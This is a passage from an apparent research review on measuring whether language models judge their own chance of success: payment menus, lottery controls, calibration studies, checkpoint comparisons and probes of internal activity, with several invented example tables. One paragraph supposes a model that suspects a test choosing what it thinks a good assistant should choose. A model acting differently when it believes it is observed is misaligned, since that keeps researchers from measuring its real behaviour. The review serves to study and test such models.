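| Starting model | 0.594 |
| Trained on correct worked solutions | 0.526 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning on correct answers | 0.320 |
| Trained to match a stronger model's probabilities on its own attempts | 0.644 |

The score of 0.320 means that after reinforcement learning, the model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. Reversing the ranking gives a score of 0.680, better than the starting model's, which shows that training didn't erase the information. Training changed the relation between early confidence and success, so a researcher can't assume that the same internal measure means the same thing before and after it.

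This measure may also have little to do with whether the model expects to succeed. A model that has learned to open every solution with the same phrase will strongly favor that phrase's first word, however hard the problem is. But after the models had finished reasoning, using confidence to select among completed solutions raised the average accuracy of the reinforcement-learning version from 57.4 to 62.8 percent, while it lowered the accuracy of the other two trained versions. A model can therefore judge its finished work well even if it is poor at judging whether to start.

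### What a base model may be choosing

A base model given the coding offer predicts how a document containing the offer would continue. If the document looks like an economics experiment, the likely continuation is a human participant's choice. If it looks like a programming forum, the continuation may be a complaint about the pay. Neither continuation has to depend on whether the model itself could write the code.

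One check is whether the base model's switching point follows its own success rate across tasks. People and models often find the same tasks hard, so the test should include tasks that are easy for people but hard for the model, and the reverse. If the model's choices follow people's success rates rather than its own, the menu is measuring a prediction about people.

Base models also often need examples to answer in the right format, and the examples can influence their choices. The template that Wang, Li and Chen show for the distilled Llama contains two made-up questions, the first answered B and the second answered A. They replaced the amounts and odds with letters so that the examples would not favor safe or risky options. But a model might still copy the last answer and choose A, or continue the alternation and choose B. A fair comparison would vary the examples and give the same ones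 to the tuned model.

Comparing switching points can also mislead when the two models differ in ability. Suppose a risk-neutral base model passes 40 percent of its coding tasks and switches to the safe payment at 50, while its tuned version passes 70 percent and switches at 75. The tuned version's switching point is 25 units higher, but it is only 5 units above what its success rate justifies, compared with 10 for the base model. Tuning has made the model attempt more tasks while bringing its choices closer to its actual chance of success.

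Researchers therefore have to measure each version's success rate, ideally in the same format as the menu, rather than assume that tuning improves it. Accuracy rose after tuning in all six models in the multiple-choice tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, but fell by about 8 to 11 percentage points in all five models in the written tests by Huang and colleagues.

A base model may already have some of an assistant's habits, because its training text may include chatbot conversations from which it could learn to accept tasks or sound modest. The comparison would then understate how much of the tuned model's behavior comes from training as an assistant. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison for leading commercial models, because the developers don't release the base versions. The evidence comes mostly from small open models, which may respond to training differently.

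### Following one model through its training

Comparing successive checkpoints, the versions that developers save during training, can narrow down when a change happened. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared the lottery choices of Olmo 3, a family of open models, after training on example answers, after preference training and after the final reinforcement learning. They used three pairs of lotteries, including an 80 percent chance of 5,000 against a guaranteed 3,500. They presented each pair as gains and as losses, in both orders, and with either stated odds or a list of past payments.

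Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of preference training or reinforcement learning. On a scale where 1 is risk-neutral and lower values mean risk aversion, the ordinary 7B assistant had a fitted value of 0.88 at all three training stages when the odds were stated. They suggest that the main differences between ordinary assistants and reasoning models arise earlier, during training on example answers.

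Three pairs of lotteries are too few to measure an attitude to risk precisely. The final reasoning models had a fitted value of 1.33, which would normally mean risk seeking, yet their choices closely matched those of someone who maximizes the average payment. The summary also omits a pattern in the fits. When the models saw lists of past gains, the fitted measure of how reliably they chose the option they valued more rose after preference training in all three series, from 1.4 to 2.9, from 22 to 1,000 and from 418 to 1,000. The sizes of these increases mean little, because the fit capped the measure at 1,000 and the formula described some of these models poorly. But their direction is consistent with preference training making choices less random.

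*How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) used a similar design for brand recommendations and included the base models. In all three series, its measure of brand preference was higher after preference training than after training on example answers, with 90 percent intervals that excluded zero. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests with unanswerable questions, however, the models' readiness to answer rose mainly during reinforcement learning. Different training stages may therefore change different parts of a choice.

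None of these checkpoint studies combines lotteries with offers that depend on the model's own performance. A study of attempt bias would need both at every stage, with each lottery's odds matched to that checkpoint's success rate. Here are invented results for a prize of 100 units:

| Checkpoint | Success rate | Switching point, lottery | Switching point, task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
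| Base model | 40% | 36 | 42 | 6 |
| After example answers | 55% | 50 | 63 | 13 |
| After preference training | 58% | 48 | 61 | 13 |
| After reinforcement learning | 70% | 60 | 81 | 21 |

The switching point for the task rises by 39 units over all of post-training, but the difference between it and the lottery's switching point rises by only 15. Better performance and a changed attitude to gambles account for the other 24. During preference training, the model becomes more cautious about both lotteries and tasks, so there is no sign that its confidence or eagerness has changed. During reinforcement learning, the difference grows by 8 units, which could be due to overconfidence, a stronger attempt bias or both.

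Subtracting the lottery result doesn't always fully remove the effect of a model's attitude to risk. For a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time but estimates 70 percent, the difference is 10 units if it is risk neutral and 13 if it values money by its square root, although it is equally overconfident in both cases. The matching-probabilities method avoids this error because it gives 70 percent either way.

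Comparisons among the later checkpoints are easier to trust than the comparison between the base model and the first tuned version, because all the later checkpoints have learned to answer as assistants. But each stage usually changes both the data and the training method. To separate their effects, researchers could train several versions of the same checkpoint on the same problems with different methods, as Li and colleagues did, and then give each version both menus. If only the version trained by reinforcement learning showed the 8-unit rise, the method would be a more likely cause than the problems.

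## How can a test separate habit from self-assessment?

In the invented checkpoint results, the model switched to the safe payment later for a task than for a matched lottery. It could have been overconfident, eager to attempt the task, or both. A researcher can separate these explanations with one more offer, in which the model must attempt the task whatever it chooses, so its choice affects only the payment.

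### Attempting the task either way

Suppose the researcher tells the model that it will write the code in any case. Before it starts, it chooses between a fixed payment of S, which it keeps even if the code fails, and a payment of R that it receives only if the code passes. As before, p is the model's estimate of its chance of success and b is its attempt bias. On an ordinary menu the model compares pR + b with S. Here it compares

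pR + b with S + b.

The bias appears on both sides and cancels out, so the model switches at pR. Neither eagerness to attempt the task nor reluctance to do the work can affect the choice. Subtracting this switching point from the one on the ordinary menu gives b, even if the researcher doesn't know how often the model succeeds.

The control can also distinguish an overconfident model from one whose eagerness grows in proportion to the reward. Varying the reward can't do this, because the two look the same on ordinary menus. In the control, the model attempts the task either way, so its eagerness doesn't affect its switching point. Even a model that attempts every task on an ordinary menu could have a normal switching point in the control.

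This design follows from the decision rule and is not an established protocol. None of the language-model experiments described so far uses it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) has the closest experiment, in which a model first answers a question and later decides whether to show its answer to a user or say "I don't know". Because the work is already done, eagerness to do it can't affect that decision, but eagerness to give the user an answer still can. The experiment also involves no payments.

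The quiz experiment by Benoît and colleagues used this control, since every student took the quiz regardless of the bet. The students' reports were still 18 percent too high because they liked betting on themselves. The control therefore removes the effect of eagerness to attempt a task, but not the effect of preferring pay that depends on one's own success.

A model that has chosen the fixed payment has no financial reason to try hard, so the researcher should measure its actual success rate on attempts where success pays. The missing incentive doesn't distort the choice itself, because that depends on how likely the model thinks it is to succeed when success pays.

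### The measurements in order

A full test would have seven steps:

1. Have the model attempt each task many times and count the successes.
2. In a separate conversation, ask how likely it is to succeed, without mentioning payments or a choice.
3. Offer safe payments against a lottery whose odds match the measured success rate.
4. Offer safe payments against a bet on another system that is known to succeed at the same rate.
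5. Offer safe payments against the model's own success, on one menu where it attempts the task either way and on an ordinary menu where taking the safe payment means skipping the task.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with different rewards and with pairs of wordings that leave the payments unchanged.
7. Record refusals as a separate outcome throughout.

A language model starts each new conversation with no memory of the earlier steps, so it can't adjust its later answers to match them, as a person might. The order matters only because the odds in steps 3 and 4 come from step 1.

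Step 1 needs many attempts. If the true success rate is 60 percent, 100 attempts give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and 1,000 attempts reduce it to about 3. The cost of running a model can limit the number of attempts. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used 50 attempts per problem for small models but only 5 for a larger reasoning model. Five attempts can't reliably distinguish a 50 percent success rate from a 70 percent one.

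An average success rate over different tasks can also mislead. If a model always solves six tasks out of ten and never solves the other four, its average is 60 percent. But if it knows which ones it can solve, it will attempt those six whenever the safe payment is below the reward and take any safe payment on the other four, so no task will have a switching point of 60. Each task in the test should therefore have a success rate near 60 percent.

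### An invented example

Suppose a model succeeds at 60 percent of attempts and the reward is 100 units. These invented switching points show how the measurements fit together:

| Measurement | Value | Change | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate times reward | 60 | | |
| Matched lottery | 54 | −6 | Risk aversion |
| Own task, attempted either way | 61 | +7 | A higher estimate of success |
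| Own task, ordinary menu | 66 | +5 | Attempt bias |

A researcher who had only the ordinary menu would see a switching point 6 units above the one the success rate justifies. That would look like slight overconfidence or eagerness, with no sign of risk aversion.

The +7 is an amount of money, and it slightly overstates the error in the model's estimate. If the model follows the power-utility formula and values a 60 percent chance of 100 units at 54, switching at 61 implies an estimate of about 66 percent, which is about 6 percentage points too high. The ordinary menu's 66 gives the same estimate only because risk aversion and eagerness happen to cancel out. The matching-probabilities method would give 66 percent directly if the model attempted the task either way.

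The 7 units depend on an accurate measurement of the success rate. If the true rate were 65 percent, a properly matched lottery would have a switching point of about 59.5, and only 1.5 of the 7 units would remain. The 5 units of attempt bias would stay the same, because they come from comparing two menus about the same task.

### A preference for betting on itself

The +7 could also reflect a model's preference for betting on itself. A model that accurately estimated its chance of success at 60 percent would switch at 61 if it valued the bet 13 percent more than the lottery because it would be winning through its own work.

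The researcher can test for this by adapting the remedy used by Benoît and colleagues and offering the model a choice between two bets on its own tasks. One pays 100 units if its code passes. The other pays 100 units if it solves an arithmetic problem drawn at random from a set, and the researcher tells it what share of that set it usually solves. The model attempts both tasks whichever bet it chooses. The researcher then repeats the offer with sets of different difficulty. If the model switches to the arithmetic bet only once its chance there exceeds 66 percent, it overestimates its chance at coding. If it switches at 60 percent, its estimate is accurate and the extra 7 units came from liking to bet on itself.

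As with people, this works only if the model likes both bets equally. It must also believe the figures for arithmetic.

The bet on another system in step 4 tests whether the model treats any bet on code differently from a lottery. If it switches at 54 for both the lottery and the other system, code makes no difference. If it switches at 58 for the other system, it may rate the code's chance of passing above the stated 60 percent, and some of the +7 may not come from self-assessment.

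Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested a similar choice with the Delegate Game. A model first sees how a teammate did on a set of questions. It then answers each new, similar question itself or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's correct answers. Nearly all the models delegated more when the teammate was more accurate, but some rarely delegated even when the teammate had answered everything correctly. Ackerman suggests that post-training may make some models reluctant to delegate.

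The game can't show which trait is responsible, because a model that keeps a question both bets on itself and gets to answer. In a better version, the model and its teammate would both answer every question, and the model would choose only whose answer counts.

Ackerman also checked whether models delegated the questions they couldn't answer. Some of these questions are easy to spot from their length or subject, so the analysis controlled for such clues and, where possible, for the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining link between a model's choices and its earlier success was weak, at most 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A researcher who offers models a choice between safe payments and tasks could use the same controls to check whether the choices reflect the model's own chances of success or how hard the task looks in general.

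### Matching results to causes

In practice a model may have several habits at once. This table shows what each would look like alone, for a success rate of 60 percent and a reward of 100 units:

| Diagnosis | Lottery | Own task, attempted either way | Own task, ordinary menu | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 60 | 70 | 70 | Switching point falls when the model learns its success rate |
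| Eagerness | 60 | 60 | 70 | Gap between the last two menus grows when a user needs the result |
| Modesty | 60 | 50 | 50 | Switching point stays low when the model learns its success rate |
| General caution | 50 | 50 | 50 | Bets on another system have the same low switching point |
| Refusal of the task | 60 | None | None | Model refuses even when the safe payment is 0 |
| Deference | Varies | Varies | Varies | Choices follow what the user seems to want |
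| No response to payment | None | None | None | Choices stay the same when the safe payment exceeds the reward |

Modesty and a sincere underestimate produce the same choices on all three menus, so the researcher has to tell the model its success rate to separate them. This works only if the model believes the figure. A model that is averse to failing at tasks but not to losing lotteries would show the opposite pattern to eagerness, with switching points of 60, 60 and 50.

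A model that ignores payments under one wording may respond to them under another. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold. It abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. They then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and with 13 of them the model abstained more than 80 percent of the time at a threshold of 100 percent. They used the paraphrase that produced the strongest response. So the prompt may partly explain why Wang and colleagues' results barely changed when they raised the penalty for errors.

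A researcher can choose the wording of a menu in the same way, but should judge each wording only on rows with an obvious answer, such as a safe payment of 120 against a reward of 100. Choosing the wording that produces the switching point that looks most sensible would build the expected result into the test.

### Asking about confidence separately

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested whether models judge themselves better when they don't have to answer at the same time. They used multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high school to expert level. In one method, the model gave its answer and its confidence together. In another, it answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. In the third, it only estimated how many of the ten it could answer correctly, and the researchers collected its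 answers separately. The average calibration errors, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Answer and confidence together | Ten answers, then an estimate | Estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

These figures are averages over the nine combinations of subject and level. (The paper's own column of averages swaps the results for Claude and GPT-4o.) The last two columns give the fairest comparison because both methods use groups of ten questions. Every model was better calibrated when it estimated without answering.

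Separate estimates were often worse on easy questions. Llama answered 90 percent of the college biology questions correctly with both the first and last methods, but its calibration error rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points when it gave its estimate separately. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may cause underconfidence on easier tasks. An estimate for ten questions doesn't show which ones the model expects to get right, so a menu about a single task needs a separate estimate for that task.

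A separate conversation doesn't remove the effects of an assistant's manner. Xu and colleagues found that models stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert and lower confidence when told to answer as a layperson, although their accuracy hardly changed. Post-training that taught a model to sound humble or authoritative could have a similar effect.

The question about confidence should also be neutral. When Barkan and colleagues measured confidence apart from the contracts, they warned models that failing a task after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The warning was meant to encourage careful estimates, but a model could state a lower number without changing its actual estimate. Asking the question with and without the warning would show how much the warning changes the answers.

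### Does stated confidence measure belief?

Kumaran's experiment tested whether models' stated confidence reflects how likely their answers are to be correct. Four models without extended reasoning answered two sets of multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence before learning that they could later withhold an answer. Kumaran used AUROC to compare how well the ratings predicted which answers were correct with how well they predicted whether the models would commit to them.

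The models rated their confidence on a scale of ten labels. For every model on both sets, these ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. Probabilities taken from the models' answer options predicted the decision and correctness about equally well in most cases. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer.

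However, a sincere mistake could produce much the same result. A model that wrongly believes it knows an answer will state high confidence and commit to it. Its confidence will then predict its decision well, but not whether the answer is right. On a menu offering a safe payment or a task, this would be overconfidence rather than an attempt bias.

Kumaran considers the related objection that stated confidence may be a noisy estimate of correctness, and that the model may decide simply by applying a threshold to it. To test this, he removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. Stated confidence therefore contains something that the answer probabilities don't capture, which could be either a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief.

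The attempt-either-way control could help here too, if the user sees the answer whichever payment the model chooses. The model then chooses only between a fixed payment and a payment for being correct. A habit of giving users answers should not affect that choice, but a mistaken belief that it can answer correctly would still lead the model to choose the payment for being correct.

### Paying for honest beliefs without changing the task

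If a researcher rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately, some questions let the model earn more by doing the task differently. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* identifies which questions avoid this problem. A researcher can always ask how much a person expects to be paid for a task. But on a test that pays for each correct answer, asking about the chance of scoring above a cutoff gives the person a reason to change how they take the test.

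Suppose a coding job has ten tests and pays 10 units for each one passed. The model can write a cautious program that is certain to pass exactly seven, or an ambitious one with a 65 percent chance of passing all ten and a 35 percent chance of passing none. The cautious program earns 70 units and the ambitious one earns 65 on average, so the model should write the cautious one.

Now suppose the researcher also asks for the chance of passing at least eight tests and rewards the report by the matching-probabilities method, with a prize of 100 units. A coin toss decides whether the model is paid for the job or for the report. Assuming honest reports, the model's average earnings are:

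| Program | Payment for the job | Payment for a report about passing at least eight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Ambitious | 65 | 71 | 68 |

The question has made the ambitious program more profitable. The researcher can avoid this by asking what share of the tests the model expects to pass, and setting the chance that the task side of the bet wins to the share the model actually passes. The model then earns 74.5 units for its report with the cautious program and 71 with the ambitious one, so both payments favor the cautious program.

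The main coding offer doesn't have this problem, because it pays only if the code passes, and the researcher asks only how likely the code is to pass.

Even if the confidence question doesn't affect the payments, it can influence the model's choice by making the model think about its chances or by giving it a number to stay consistent with. To measure this, the researcher can run the menu in two sets of fresh conversations, one with the confidence question first and one without it. If the switching point is 66 without the question and 62 with it, the question has changed the choice.

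### Solving the task before choosing

Barkan and colleagues switched off reasoning so that models couldn't solve a task before choosing whether to attempt it. Their coding results therefore come from models working without one of their main abilities.

They suggest repeating the contract experiment with tasks that take many steps and that a model can't finish in its hidden reasoning, such as repairing a large software project when the model can open the files and run the tests only after it has chosen. Another option is to switch off reasoning for the choice and allow it for the attempt. The offer has to say that the model can reason during the attempt, because the model might otherwise estimate its chances as if it couldn't. The researcher also has to measure the success rate with reasoning on.

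### When the model doubts the offer

In the worked example, the −6 could reflect doubt that the researcher will pay after a win, instead of risk aversion. A risk-neutral model would also switch at 54 for the matched lottery if it put the chance of nonpayment at 10 percent, because 60 × 0.9 is 54.

One check is to offer the model a choice between a safe payment and 100 units that it receives if something certain is true, such as 7 being an odd number. A model that trusts both promises equally should switch to the safe payment once that payment reaches 100 units. If it switches at 90, it doubts payments that come with conditions. The same doubt would affect both the lottery and bets on its own success, so comparing the two still removes most of the effect.

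A model that suspects a test may choose what it thinks a good assistant should choose. The researcher could present the offer openly as an experiment in one version and as part of a normal job in another. A difference in the model's choices would show that the setting matters, but not which version reflects the model's estimate. Suspicion can also look like an attempt bias if it affects the ordinary menu and the attempt-either-way menu differently.

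### Predicting success from internal activity

With an open model, a researcher can also look for signs of likely success in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it reads a question. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) did this for six open models in *No Answer Needed*. They recorded each model's activity after it had read a question but before it started to answer, then averaged the activity separately for the questions it went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong.

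If w is the difference between the two averages, μ is their midpoint and h is the activity for a new question, the score for that question is

(h − μ) · w / |w|.

A higher score means that the activity looks more like the activity before correct answers. Researchers call a simple formula of this kind a probe. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted it to trivia questions and then tested it on other subjects. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a predictor that used only the text of the question. These are the AUROC scores for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B:

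| Questions | Text only | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.759 | 0.580 | 0.826 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.583 | 0.594 | 0.708 |
| Countries of cities | 0.672 | 0.694 | 0.880 |
| Olympic medals | 0.568 | 0.665 | 0.770 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.449 | 0.913 | 0.835 |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.499 |

The probe was the best predictor for all four kinds of factual question. It was no better than chance on the school math problems and worse than stated confidence on simple arithmetic. For the other five models, the text-only predictor was slightly better than the probe on trivia but usually worse on new subjects.

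Lugoloobi and colleagues had more success with math and code by fitting probes directly to those tasks. On coding problems, their probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 for the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, compared with 0.86 for a predictor based on the problem's wording. For the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, the coding scores were only 0.67 to 0.71.

Longer reasoning made success harder to predict. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort on math problems from low to high, its success rate rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information remained in a form the simple probe missed. A model may also be unable to predict the outcome of its reasoning before it starts.

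On a set of competition math problems, the probes predicted how hard each problem was for people more accurately than how often the model would solve it. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. A model that bases its bets on human difficulty could therefore misjudge the tasks where its abilities differ most from people's.

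A probe is a poor measure of belief even when it predicts success well. The researcher fits it to actual results, so it picks up anything that helps predict them, whether or not the model uses that information when it chooses. If an overconfident model's activity contains signs that it will fail, the probe may use those signs even though the model doesn't. The probe's score is also not a probability. A researcher could convert it into one by matching it to past success rates, but that would calibrate it on average, removing the overconfidence the test is meant to detect.

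Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues do report a link between the probe's scores and behavior. The scores were lower when models replied "I don't know" than when they gave other wrong answers. But the researchers had counted "I don't know" as wrong when they fitted the probe, which may have contributed to the lower scores.

Kumaran's results from two Gemma models show why success and choice need to be measured separately. The models' activity just after answering predicted whether they would later commit to the answer, even though they had not yet received any information about that choice. The pattern associated with the decision was almost unrelated to the one associated with being correct. A probe for success could therefore miss much of what determines whether a model takes a bet. A probe fitted to the model's choices could pick up its attempt bias along with its belief about whether it will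 succeed.
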